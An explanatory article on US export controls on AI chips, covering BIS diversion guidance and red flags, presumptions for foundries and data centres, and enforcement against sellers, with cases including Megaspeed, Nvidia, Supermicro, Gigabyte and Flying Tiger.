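The guidance also tells companies not to "self-blind", for example by instructing sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the final destination. BIS usually treats a policy of avoiding bad news as an aggravating factor. But the general guidance does not require a distributor to ask customers for more than a name, an address and a payment, and a distributor that asks only for these will see fewer red flags than one that also asks for floor plans.

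BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued on 13 May 2025, narrowed that gap for AI chips by adding 11 red flags and a list of checks to make on new customers. The checks cover such things as the customer's owners, the end user, the installation address and a signed certificate of the intended use. BIS presents the certificate's contents as best practice, but adds that a customer's refusal to attest to them may be a red flag. The guidance covers domestic customers as well as foreign ones, which matters for resellers such as Earthmade.

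### Distributors, new companies and data centres without power

A distributor buys goods to resell, so its order alone does not settle where they will end up. BIS's general guidance treats an unknown end user as a red flag when the seller customises or installs the product and so would normally know who the user is. BIS gives the example of chipmaking equipment ordered by a distributor that has no factory, and adds that the same concern applies to advanced computing items. Naming a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport, as the final destination is another red flag.

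Distributors also routinely hold stock for customers they haven't found yet. In the May 2025 guidance, BIS suggests that the buyer state whether it will use the goods, hold them as stock or resell them, and name the next customer if it is reselling. Even if a distributor truthfully answers "stock", the seller still doesn't know where the servers will go. The seller could hold the servers until the distributor names a buyer, but that would remove much of the reason for using a distributor.

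BIS also tells sellers to check when a company was founded and to look more closely at those founded after October 2022, when the controls began. Its red flags include customers that bought no advanced chips before that month and customers whose purchases rose sharply afterwards. According to Morrison Foerster, ALX Solutions, whose owners face charges in California, was formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips in the case. Morrison Foerster also says ALX failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore, a visit to confirm that hardware is where the exporter declared it to be.

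The founding date is weak evidence by itself. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so many honest AI companies are also new, and many older ones bought their first accelerators after that. The date is more useful alongside other evidence. ALX, for example, allegedly received payments from companies not named in the shipping papers.

A lease can be forged, but a data centre's power supply is harder to fake. BIS treats it as a red flag when a data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers it is buying. An eight-GPU H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts. At Earthmade's price, the $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent on Supermicro servers would have bought roughly 8,900 of them, which would need about 90 megawatts before cooling. The exact figure depends on the mix, since newer servers cost more and use more power, but it would still be that of a very large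 data centre. Besides the lease, a seller could have asked for the customer's electricity contract and confirmed it with the supplier.

BIS also recommends extra scrutiny for data centres that can run 10 megawatts or more of such servers, because they could rent out a great deal of computing power to Chinese companies. That cutoff is high by current standards, since a data centre can reach the November 2026 threshold for serving Chinese companies with servers that need less than one megawatt.

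### When the seller has to disprove what BIS suspects

When BIS relies on red flags, it still has to show that the seller knew. Under a presumption, a fact is treated as established unless the company shows otherwise.

Since November 2026, BIS has expected suppliers selling to a foreign data centre to obtain records of how it screens its own customers, including who owns or controls them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that if the data centre will not or cannot give enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This largely closes the gap left by the general guidance, because a supplier can no longer claim ignorance on the grounds that it never asked. Holland & Knight adds that suppliers also have to consider customers from other countries that train models for a Chinese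 company.

Another presumption, in force since January 2025, applies to foundries and packagers, whose customers can misdescribe a die or hide how it will be packaged. Foundries and packagers must assume that a logic chip made with an advanced process, roughly the 16-nanometre generation or newer, is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a. They can overcome the presumption in one of these ways:

- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets the conditions for an "authorised" one.
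- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packager on BIS's approved list does the packaging and confirms the transistor count.

At first, a chip designer from Taiwan or one of two groups of mostly allied countries could count as authorised if it had no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country and agreed to provide information about its orders, which the foundry would pass to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS planned this status as temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer also had to have applied for approval, and its authorised status would end 180 days after it applied unless BIS had approved the application by then. A designer that applied on 1 May 2026, for example, would have until 28 October to be approved.

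Under the November 2026 rule, certain designers can no longer use the two routes based on counting transistors. According to the National Law Review, these are designers located in, or with an ultimate parent based in, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or the countries that already faced licence requirements. Suppose a Malaysian start-up designs a camera chip with 10 billion transistors and has it made in Taiwan on an advanced process. Until November 2026, the foundry could treat the chip as uncontrolled if an approved packager confirmed the transistor count. Now the start-up needs BIS's approval, because Malaysia is not among the places whose designers can be authorised. Without that approval, the foundry needs a licence to send the chip anywhere in the world.

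The change makes it much harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a front company in Singapore, because a plausible story about the chip is no longer enough. It also burdens honest designers in the same countries and their suppliers. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, reports that the approved-packager route had let chip companies process orders from third-country designers quickly, and that its narrowing affects Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers.

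BIS has also used presumptions against buyers. On the day it issued its May 2025 guidance on diversion, it also issued guidance that, according to Morrison Foerster, created a presumption that dealings in certain China-linked AI chips would violate US export controls. The law firm Hughes Hubbard read that day's announcements as groundwork for more enforcement based on high probability.

### Four sellers

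Suppose four companies each made a sale in June 2026, when a shipment to Malaysia needed no licence unless the buyer was Chinese-owned.

If a server maker in Texas ships an H200 server directly to a company in Shenzhen because a clerk has classified it as an ordinary computer, the server maker is liable for a civil penalty even though nobody intended anything wrong. BIS's *Exporter's Responsibility*, an old notice to exporters, makes clear that the exporter must decide whether a shipment needs a licence. If a manager noticed the mistake and let the server go, General Prohibition Ten also applies, and if the manager knew that this was unlawful, it may be a crime.

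Another server maker sells 20 H200 servers to a company in Kuala Lumpur, whose lease, bank references and electricity contract are convincing forgeries. The buyer sends the servers on to Shenzhen, which is an unlicensed re-export. The seller has no knowledge of this and no criminal liability, but it may still have civil liability, because BIS could argue that the servers were bound for China from the start and that the seller's own shipment was therefore an unlicensed export to China. BIS would have some trouble making this argument after telling sellers that they can rely on customers' statements when there are no red flags. JD Supra points out that Congress made culpability a factor in setting civil penalties, so a careful seller should at least expect any penalty to be small. The administrative judge in the Iran Air case thought that a warning would have been enough.

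In a variation on this case, the only change is that the buyer sends a genuine lease for a room with power for two servers. A salesperson notices, says nothing, and ships all 20 before the end of the quarter. The seller has left a red flag unresolved, and BIS can argue that it consciously disregarded the facts. One mismatch may not amount to a high probability of diversion, since the buyer could have been about to move to a larger site. But the seller didn't ask, so it has no innocent explanation on file. If the buyer really was moving and the servers stayed in Malaysia, there was probably no violation for the seller to have known about.

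The fourth company sells 500 empty server chassis to a wholesaler in Malaysia. Two resales later, a workshop in Shenzhen fits some of them with smuggled H200 GPUs. The chassis are EAR99 goods that need no licence for most buyers, and the company knew nothing about the workshop. None of the three grounds applies to the company, although whoever sent the GPUs to China broke the law.

The company's responsibility can change later if the workshop asks it to repair or upgrade one of the altered machines. Under BIS's guidance, that request is a red flag because a third party has modified the product for a more advanced use that would normally need a licence. The original sale remains lawful, but the company may violate General Prohibition Ten if it does the work without resolving the red flag.

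### Should the last two sellers be treated alike?

There is a serious argument that the law should treat the seller that ignored the lease and the seller of the chassis alike. In both cases, a stranger in Shenzhen ends up with a working AI server, though neither company sold to a barred buyer or intended the result. Any difference in their penalties depends partly on luck, such as which document the buyer sent and whether a salesperson read it. If the controls are meant to keep computing power out of China, it may seem odd to punish one seller and not the other. Under civil liability without fault, a company can already owe a penalty even if it did not know the relevant facts.

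The argument can lead to the conclusion that both companies should pay, since both profit from a market in which diversion is common, or that neither should, because a manufacturer cannot control what people do with its products after a sale.

The usual reply is that the two companies had different choices when they sold. The server maker could easily have asked one question, and the answer might have led it to stop the shipment. The chassis maker would have learned nothing by asking its wholesaler the same question, because the wholesaler didn't know about the workshop either. Penalizing the chassis maker would give it no useful precaution to take except selling less, and would do little to stop the workshop, which could buy a Chinese chassis. This is a good reason to require some knowledge before holding a company responsible for a part that only later became sensitive.

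But the reply assumes that nobody can find a useful precaution until a red flag appears. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the district court that first ruled against FedEx thought it reasonable to hold carriers to a higher standard because they are "repeat players" with the knowledge and scale to deal with the rules. A company that handles millions of parcels can improve its screening software before any particular parcel looks suspicious. The same reasoning might apply to a large memory producer, but hardly to a small maker of metal boxes.

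The foundry rules show how the law can separate these cases. A foundry that makes a modest die is in much the same position as the chassis maker, since another company may later build the die into something powerful. BIS identified dies as a part whose later assembly matters, and required foundries and packagers to check facts they could verify before shipping, whether or not they had received red flags. It did not hold them responsible for every unexpected use. This approach is fairer than penalising a seller afterwards for a stranger's work, but it requires BIS to say in advance which parts matter. BIS can do that for dies and high-bandwidth memory, but a seller of chassis, fans or power supplies usually has nothing to check that would distinguish an honest buyer from a smuggler.

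## Who has been punished so far, and who has not?

By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 defendants with smuggling AI chips. Two of them, Liaw and Chang, held senior posts at Supermicro, but most of the others are brokers, resellers or owners of small trading companies. As of early December 2026, prosecutors had not charged any chip designer or large server maker, including Nvidia and Supermicro.

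Large manufacturers have paid penalties in other export cases, but none has so far paid one over AI chips. The table includes the companies in the AI chip cases that have paid nothing.

| Company | Channel | What it knew | Legal ground | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine (1987) | Machine tools sold to the Soviet Union under a false description | Staff falsified the export papers | Japanese export law, then an act of the US Congress | Small fine in Japan; three-year US import ban |
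| Supermicro (2006) | Motherboards that reached Iran | Pleaded guilty to a felony | US criminal law | Fine of $150,000 |
| Cadence Design Systems (2025) | Front company for a listed Chinese university | Staff in China knew and hid it from colleagues | Criminal conspiracy | About $140 million |
| Hao Global (2025) | GPUs relabelled in a US warehouse | The owner knew | Smuggling and unlawful export | Guilty pleas by company and owner |
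| Applied Materials (2026) | Machines finished in South Korea | Knew the customer, misread the rules | Civil liability | $252.5 million |
| Supermicro (sales of 2024–2025) | Alleged front buyer in Southeast Asia | A board member allegedly knew; compliance staff were allegedly deceived | None so far | None so far |
| Megaspeed (2026) | Singapore cloud company suspected of passing chips to China | Denies wrongdoing | Entity List, without charges | Licences presumed denied |
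| Nvidia | Chips that reached Megaspeed and others | Denies knowing of diversion | None so far | None so far |

### Manufacturers that paid

In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. A Norwegian company, Kongsberg, supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine staff had described the machines to Japanese officials as a simpler model that needed no special approval. A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, roughly $16,000 at the time, and gave two employees suspended sentences.

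The American response was much harsher and reached the parent company. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned within hours of a Senate vote to block the company's US sales for at least two years, according to Observer. The law that Congress passed in 1988 was milder, barring Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years but barring the parent only from federal contracts. The parent was punished over papers that its subsidiary's staff had falsified, although no US court decided what the parent knew.

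Supermicro pleaded guilty in a criminal export case in 2006, which cost it about half the price of one H100 server in the Earthmade orders. The case is too old to be much evidence of the company's compliance today, but Supermicro had been through it long before prosecutors charged its co-founder.

Cadence Design Systems is a closer comparison. The California company sells software and hardware that engineers use to design chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$140 million penalty for illegal exports*, Cadence agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to criminal violations. For more than six years, Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary had supplied design tools to a Chinese university on the Entity List through a front company, and employees of the subsidiary had hidden this from others. US criminal law can hold a company responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work,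 even if they hide it from the compliance department, so the concealment did not protect Cadence.

Prosecutors allege similar concealment at Supermicro on a much larger scale, but they charged individuals, not the company. Supermicro says it is cooperating, and prosecutors may still be gathering evidence, partly from Sun.

Export cases against companies also take years. Cadence pleaded guilty in 2025 to offences that ended in 2021, and Applied Materials settled in 2026 over shipments that ended in 2022. On a similar schedule, a case about servers that Supermicro shipped in 2025 would end around 2029, so the lack of a charge in 2026 is weak evidence that none will come.

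### Megaspeed before the scandal

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power on Nvidia hardware. Singapore corporate records cited by the Associated Press show that it had no revenue in 2023 and more than $294 million in 2024 (MPR News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026). Its total assets grew about 90-fold from late 2023 to 2024, to almost $3 billion. Reuters found that Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware whose export to China the United States restricts (relayed in The Standard, *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes*, 2026).

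Those contracts come to about 45 times Megaspeed's 2024 revenue. Cloud companies buy hardware before they can rent it out and often borrow heavily to do so, so the ratio is less damning than it looks. But a seller that saw these figures had good reason to ask who Megaspeed's customers and lenders were.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. Its joint statement with the Justice Department, which The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises, gives this order of events:

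1. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed.
2. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive.
3. In the same month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.
4. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which has produced no charges.

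The joint statement does not explain why Nvidia stopped selling. The timing suggests that the request for records contributed, although Nvidia may already have had doubts. Unless Megaspeed had a Chinese or other restricted parent, Nvidia's earlier sales to it needed no licence, so any liability would depend mostly on what Nvidia knew, which the records might show.

Officials and reporters disagree about what happened next. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report to that effect. The departments issued their statement a week later, on 16 November 2026, partly to address what they called inaccurate information in public reporting. Both accounts could be partly right if Commerce paused its work while the Justice Department carried on. Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into how much influence Nvidia had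 over the Commerce investigation.

Megaspeed denies diverting chips. In December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" that it had exported any to China, and in November 2026 it said it had hired a US law firm to take a "comprehensive census" of its chips. An independent count would test the most specific allegation against it, the gap of about 50,000 GPUs between its imports and Nvidia's catalogue. According to Observer, Huang told Bloomberg on 29 October that Nvidia had counted every GPU deployed at Megaspeed. Nvidia's count could be accurate even if the gap is real, because a count of installed GPUs misses any that never reached Megaspeed's data centres.

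### Huang's resignation and what Nvidia knew

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after admitting that he had been unfaithful to his wife. Press reports had linked him to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. US officials reportedly suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, and China denies it. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports Attorney General Todd Blanche's statement that investigators had not concluded whether she was a spy.

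The relationship matters for export law because a company can be treated as knowing what its senior people know. If Megaspeed was diverting chips and its executive told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Nvidia could hardly claim ignorance. No public evidence shows that she did. Huang has told lawmakers that he doesn't believe he gave her sensitive information, but that doesn't address what she may have told him.

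Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO lasted 11 days and was not a penalty for an export violation. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The company cited President Trump's backing and assurances from senior officials that his return posed no national security risk. The board has set up a committee to oversee export compliance. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) adds that Nvidia will hire three compliance and security officers who report to Huang. This gives compliance staff direct access to the CEO, but it's an odd arrangement while Congress is asking what he knew.

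On 1 December, Huang answered questions from House members for 11 hours behind closed doors. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he acknowledged some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but maintained that Nvidia had not known. This does not by itself establish diversion, because some chips reached China lawfully. The Korea Times cites House Foreign Affairs Committee records showing that US chipmakers have had approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips there, including H200s.

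A Republican senator has asked for the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia. Their dates will matter as much as their contents. A letter warning Nvidia about Megaspeed before June 2025 would be a red flag, and Nvidia would need to explain any later sale. If the first warning came after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, that would support Huang's account, at least for this customer.

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026). The phrase is close to the EAR's definition of knowledge, which includes deliberately avoiding facts. But Mast was describing Huang's general attitude to national security, and a civil or criminal case would need evidence about particular shipments.

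Senator Elizabeth Warren went further at a Senate hearing two days later, saying in her opening statement that Huang had lied about smuggling and about counting Megaspeed's chips, some of which were reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). No court has tested her claims, the diversion allegations against Megaspeed or the suspicion about Alice Huang. Blanche has said that Nvidia is not a target of an investigation, but that was its status in December 2026, and new evidence could change it.

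### Punishment by listing

On 23 November, the day Huang returned, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* gives the reason as a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced computing products. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury makes such decisions and does not have to prove a violation in court. The rule adding the companies did not specify the products involved or the intended recipients.

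The listing is therefore more like a precaution than a verdict, although it may damage a company that depends on Nvidia hardware as much as a conviction would. BIS can list a foreign company without arresting or extraditing anyone or finding assets to seize. For intermediaries outside the United States, it is often the only sanction available.

The effect of this listing was disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who worked on export controls, pointed out that BIS had not added the Footnote 4 marker, which extends US control over a listed company's purchases to more foreign-made goods. He claimed that without it the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's processors, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

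Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* responds that the worldwide direct product rule already covers advanced accelerators, wherever they are made. This is true of any chip in 3A090, but McGuire's objection still holds for weaker foreign-made chips, which Megaspeed may be able to buy without a US licence.

For advanced chips, the listing mostly tightened the four-day-old licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand by adding a presumption that BIS will refuse. It also extended the requirement to everything else subject to the EAR, including minor items such as a US-made replacement fan. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, and the listing did nothing to recover any chips Megaspeed had received or passed on before then.

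Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said that Commerce still had to explain the delay, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also complained publicly. Waiting can be legitimate, since a listing can alert suspects during a criminal investigation. But the delay went beyond Megaspeed. BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and Reuters had reported in June that the United States was holding off on listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT.

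Before that pause, BIS listed intermediaries quite often:

- In September 2025 it added 32 companies and other parties, 23 of them in China and the rest in India, Iran, Singapore, Taiwan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Its reasons, as Mondaq's *BIS Announces Addition Of 32 Entities To The Entity List* gives them, included obtaining US goods for the foundry SMIC, diverting goods to Russia and evading end-use checks.
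- In October 2025 it added 26 parties and three addresses in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, according to International Trade Insights. Listing an address makes it harder for a shell company to escape by changing its name, as long as it doesn't also change its office.

The pause also covered the months after prosecutors described Company-1's alleged role in the largest smuggling case. OBON, which Bloomberg identified as Company-1, was not among the seven companies that BIS named on 23 November either. BIS had frozen shipments to Company-1, but unlike the public list, such a freeze gives other suppliers no warning to stay away.

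### Small exporters and false certificates

People inside the United States who arranged shipments themselves have fared worst. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the US Department of Justice. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. Because Hsu owned the company, prosecutors did not need to work out who in it knew about the smuggling.

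In one of the March 2026 cases, the U.S. Department of Justice says that a defendant named English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company. Six hundred of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not destined for China, and paid over $20 million of the price. He and others allegedly discussed the seller's upcoming compliance review by email.

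A buyer who lies on the certificate has signed a false statement, which is much easier for prosecutors to prove than a private understanding among brokers. The same certificate is evidence that the seller asked the right question, so a manufacturer that collects such certificates and has no red flags is well protected from a criminal charge, even if the customer lied. Whether the certificate stops any servers from being diverted depends on how carefully someone checks it.

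Arrests may also come late for small operators. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the four people behind the Florida scheme, who used a property company as a front, operated from September 2023 until the arrests in November 2025.

### Does size explain who gets punished?

In the AI chip cases, prosecutors have charged the people who allegedly lied to manufacturers, and BIS has listed some foreign intermediaries. No maker of AI hardware has yet paid a penalty for a lawful shipment that a customer in a transit country later diverted. Most of the Chinese companies that allegedly ended up with the servers have not been charged either.

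Being large and strategically important does not necessarily protect an American company from punishment, since Applied Materials is both and paid the maximum civil penalty. Political protection is still a reasonable suspicion in Nvidia's case, because Trump lobbied its board to reinstate Huang and the company is central to US policy on AI. But the clearer difference between the companies is in the evidence. Applied Materials made its own shipments to a customer that it knew to be restricted, and Cadence's employees knew who was behind the front company. For Nvidia and Supermicro, authorities would have to show that the company knew about someone else's later shipment, or persuade a court that liability without fault reaches that far.

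Settlements make these comparisons less reliable. When a company settles, no judge decides whether the government was right about what the company knew or about the law. The amount paid reflects negotiation and the value of the goods as well as blame. Applied Materials paid more than Cadence, even though Cadence admitted a crime and BIS described Applied Materials' mistake as a misunderstanding.

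Penalty totals are also a poor measure of how strict enforcement has become. Commerce says its penalties have risen eighteen-fold over the Biden administration's, but one settlement the size of Applied Materials' can account for much of that increase. Mondaq dates the violations in that settlement from November 2020 to July 2022. They involved chipmaking machines, so the penalty is weak evidence of how BIS treats the sale of AI servers through distributors.

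Criminal cases are a biased sample, because investigators find smuggling where participants leave messages on their phones, relabel boxes in front of cameras or send money from implausible companies. A manager at a large manufacturer who suspects a customer and decides not to ask leaves much less evidence. Liaw's trial may produce some of that missing evidence, because his defence will probably examine what others at Supermicro knew when they approved the sales.

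## Why are resellers so hard to check?

A reseller that buys 50 GPU baseboards for stock can truthfully tell the maker that it has no end user to declare, because it hasn't yet found the customer who will build them into servers. Someone else may then run those servers. Distributors of ordinary electronics routinely work this way, and nobody expects them to trace a power supply to its final owner.

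In *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026), an investigation by the international journalists' network ICIJ, the German chipmaker Infineon acknowledged that it is "extremely challenging" to monitor a product's resale over its whole life. This is plainly true of small chips that sell by the million, but it is a weaker excuse for an eight-GPU server that costs several hundred thousand dollars. Few resellers can afford to stockpile such servers, so one that orders a large number probably has a buyer in mind, and the maker can reasonably ask who it is.

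### What an end-user statement covers

An end-user statement is a signed form in which a buyer names the party that will use the goods and gives an address and a purpose. The buyer may know nothing about a sale two steps later, and the maker often has no independent source to check the form against. Even a form filled out honestly may name the company that pays for the hardware but not the one that will operate it.

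A customer's billing address can be in a different country from its headquarters, and Nvidia's accounts give some idea of the scale. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* reports that in November 2025 Nvidia switched from sorting its revenue by customers' billing addresses to sorting it by the location of their headquarters. The change added $7.9 billion to the 2024 billings attributed to customers headquartered in China. Nvidia cautions that a customer's headquarters, the end user and the shipping destination may all differ, so the figure does not measure diversion. But whether a sale in Singapore needed a licence depended on the location of the customer's headquarters, which a seller that checked only the billing address would have missed.

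A maker's contract binds only the company it sells to directly. The maker can forbid its distributor to sell to China and stop supplying a distributor that does. The distributor can put the same clause in its contract with a reseller, but the maker has no contract with that reseller and cannot demand its records or visit its warehouse. After three sales, the maker relies on each company to have repeated the clause and to enforce it against a paying customer.

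In a case being prosecuted in Singapore, Aperia International resold 917 servers to two companies in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Prosecutors allege that the buyers had reason to believe the servers were linked to criminal activity by Aperia, and have charged a man who held senior posts at both companies. A manufacturer could have checked Aperia thoroughly without learning of either buyer.

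Many resales are also too small to stand out. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that analyses trade and corporate records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is less than the price of one server in the alleged Earthmade order.

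A reseller's age or reputation alone also can't show that it is safe to supply. WireScreen, a company that maps Chinese corporate ownership, found that the suppliers of Nvidia chips to Tsinghua University in Beijing ranged from established infrastructure companies to new firms with hardly any history. A reseller that is caught can carry on under another name. The Wire China's *The Sanctions Sieve* (2023) found at least four unsanctioned companies with direct links to Winninc and AOOK, two chip resellers under US sanctions, and many of the four were still shipping chips to Russia. The reporters linked them through ownership data, website registrations, Hong Kong company records and addresses, which is more work than most sellers would do before a routine order.

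### A reseller is also a re-exporter

A baseboard with H200s on it is controlled whoever owns it, even if the owner is a reseller with no end product of its own. A Singapore wholesaler therefore needs a licence to send one to Hong Kong or to sell one to a Chinese company's Singapore office, and it is liable for its own shipment even if it did not know the rules.

The argument works better for a company further up the chain. In 2025, a Malaysian wholesaler could sell the same baseboard to another Malaysian-owned firm without a licence, and the wholesaler's responsibility for what that firm did next depended largely on what the wholesaler knew. The argument also works for a seller of empty chassis. Since November 2026, however, saying that goods are for stock has not been enough in Malaysia, because a sale between two resellers there generally needs a licence for a named recipient and use.

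### Runli's servers for Russia

Foshan Runli Technology, a Chinese reseller, advertised restricted hardware openly. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* reports that WireScreen counted dozens of adverts for restricted chips on Runli's Russian-language Telegram channel since November 2025. On 12 October 2026, Runli offered 80 servers built on Nvidia's B300, a newer relative of the B200. It said the servers were in Malaysia and that it would ship them through Hong Kong to Russia, or to another country by arrangement. Eighty servers would hold 640 GPUs and be worth about $80 million at the price Reuters had reported for China's grey market.

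Trade data show that Runli shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies over the past three years, but the records do not name the processors' manufacturers. WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted Nvidia chips, or determine how the buyers used the equipment. It identified one customer as PSK Patriot, a St Petersburg electronics firm that says it supplies Russian defence orders. The European Union sanctioned the firm in October 2026.

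The adverts are weak evidence that the 80 servers even exist, because a reseller can advertise machines it hopes to find once a customer has paid a deposit, and several resellers may offer the same ones. They are better evidence that Runli expected Russian customers to believe the offer and did not fear being caught making it.

Trade records can show more when they name the model. Tom's Hardware's *Indian firms secretly funneled AMD, Nvidia AI GPUs to Russia* cites Bloomberg's finding that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian drug company, shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024. Shipping papers for more than 800 of them listed Malaysia as the country of origin. The exports were legal under Indian trade rules. Purchases on that scale by a drug company should have prompted questions, but checking its name against a sanctions list would not have raised any.

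Runli seems to have understood the law, since it warned its followers on the day the new US rule took effect that it could no longer promise lawful re-export of hardware held in Malaysia or Hong Kong. The route was already unlawful without a US licence, because BIS has treated Hong Kong like mainland China since 2020 and has had a policy of refusing licences for Russia since February 2022. The harder problem is enforcing that law against a company in Foshan. BIS could put Runli on the Entity List, but that would matter only to suppliers who check the list.

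### Gigabyte and the rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a rack made by the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. The rack, a GB300 NVL72, holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs. According to NOWnews' *技嘉被點名！彭博追查輝達GB300流入中國 公司急重訊澄清*, a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had used the equipment as collateral to borrow 96 million yuan, about $14 million, and the loan filing listed the rack's serial number. Reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte was the maker.

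When Bloomberg asked who had bought the rack, Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy. On 29 November, it announced that it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 as a sample, after obtaining export permits. It did not name the customer. Gigabyte's spokesman, Vincent Liu, held a press conference the next day. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte could not explain how the rack had reached Shanghai, where it said the machine should not have been. The company believed it had since made more small shipments to the same customer.

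The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* reports that the customer had also signed an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations. The reports do not specify which government issued the permits. It was probably Taiwan, since a Malaysian-owned buyer needed no US licence in late 2025. Either way, a permit shows that officials accepted the declared recipient when the rack left, but does not show what the recipient did with it.

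Liu also questioned whether the rack was in Shanghai. In UDN's *伺服器遭轉賣上海*, a Taiwanese news report, he points out that a serial number in a document does not prove where the machine is, and says Gigabyte will presume the customer innocent until it has heard the customer's side. His point about the evidence is fair, since borrowers sometimes invent collateral. But a borrower who made up this rack would have needed the serial number of a real one, of the right model, that had gone to Malaysia a year earlier, so someone in Shanghai very likely had either the rack or its papers.

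### An inspection arranged from the inside

In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, charged people at almost every point where someone might have stopped a sale of 130 Supermicro servers with B300 GPUs. Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server trader, had declared that it would install the servers in Taiwan.

Flying Tiger had to pass several checks for its order of 130 servers. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), buyers must be on Nvidia's whitelist, document the end user and end use for Nvidia and Supermicro to verify, and agree not to resell. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies must also inspect the site. Some reports put the threshold at eight or more, but Flying Tiger's order was above either threshold.

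Prosecutors allege that Flying Tiger got onto the whitelist by means they have not disclosed. It rented space from Chief Telecom, a data-centre company that lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers. According to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026), an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang and a Supermicro employee took "unsuspecting" colleagues to the data centre and hid that Flying Tiger had never leased enough room. Chang then reported the inspection as complete, and Supermicro approved the sale.

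The order went through Albatron Technology, a Supermicro distributor whose chief executive is among the accused. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, citing the trade publication Digitimes, reports that this arrangement spared Flying Tiger some of Supermicro's scrutiny. The servers moved in three transactions:

| Transaction | Servers | Alleged outcome |
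|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | Went to a Chinese buyer after the original buyer could not pay |
| Second | 64 | Went to Chinese buyers; of these and the first two, 50 travelled through Indonesia and 16 directly |
| Third | 64 | Eight reached China through Japan and Hong Kong; the authorities stopped the other 56 in Taiwan |

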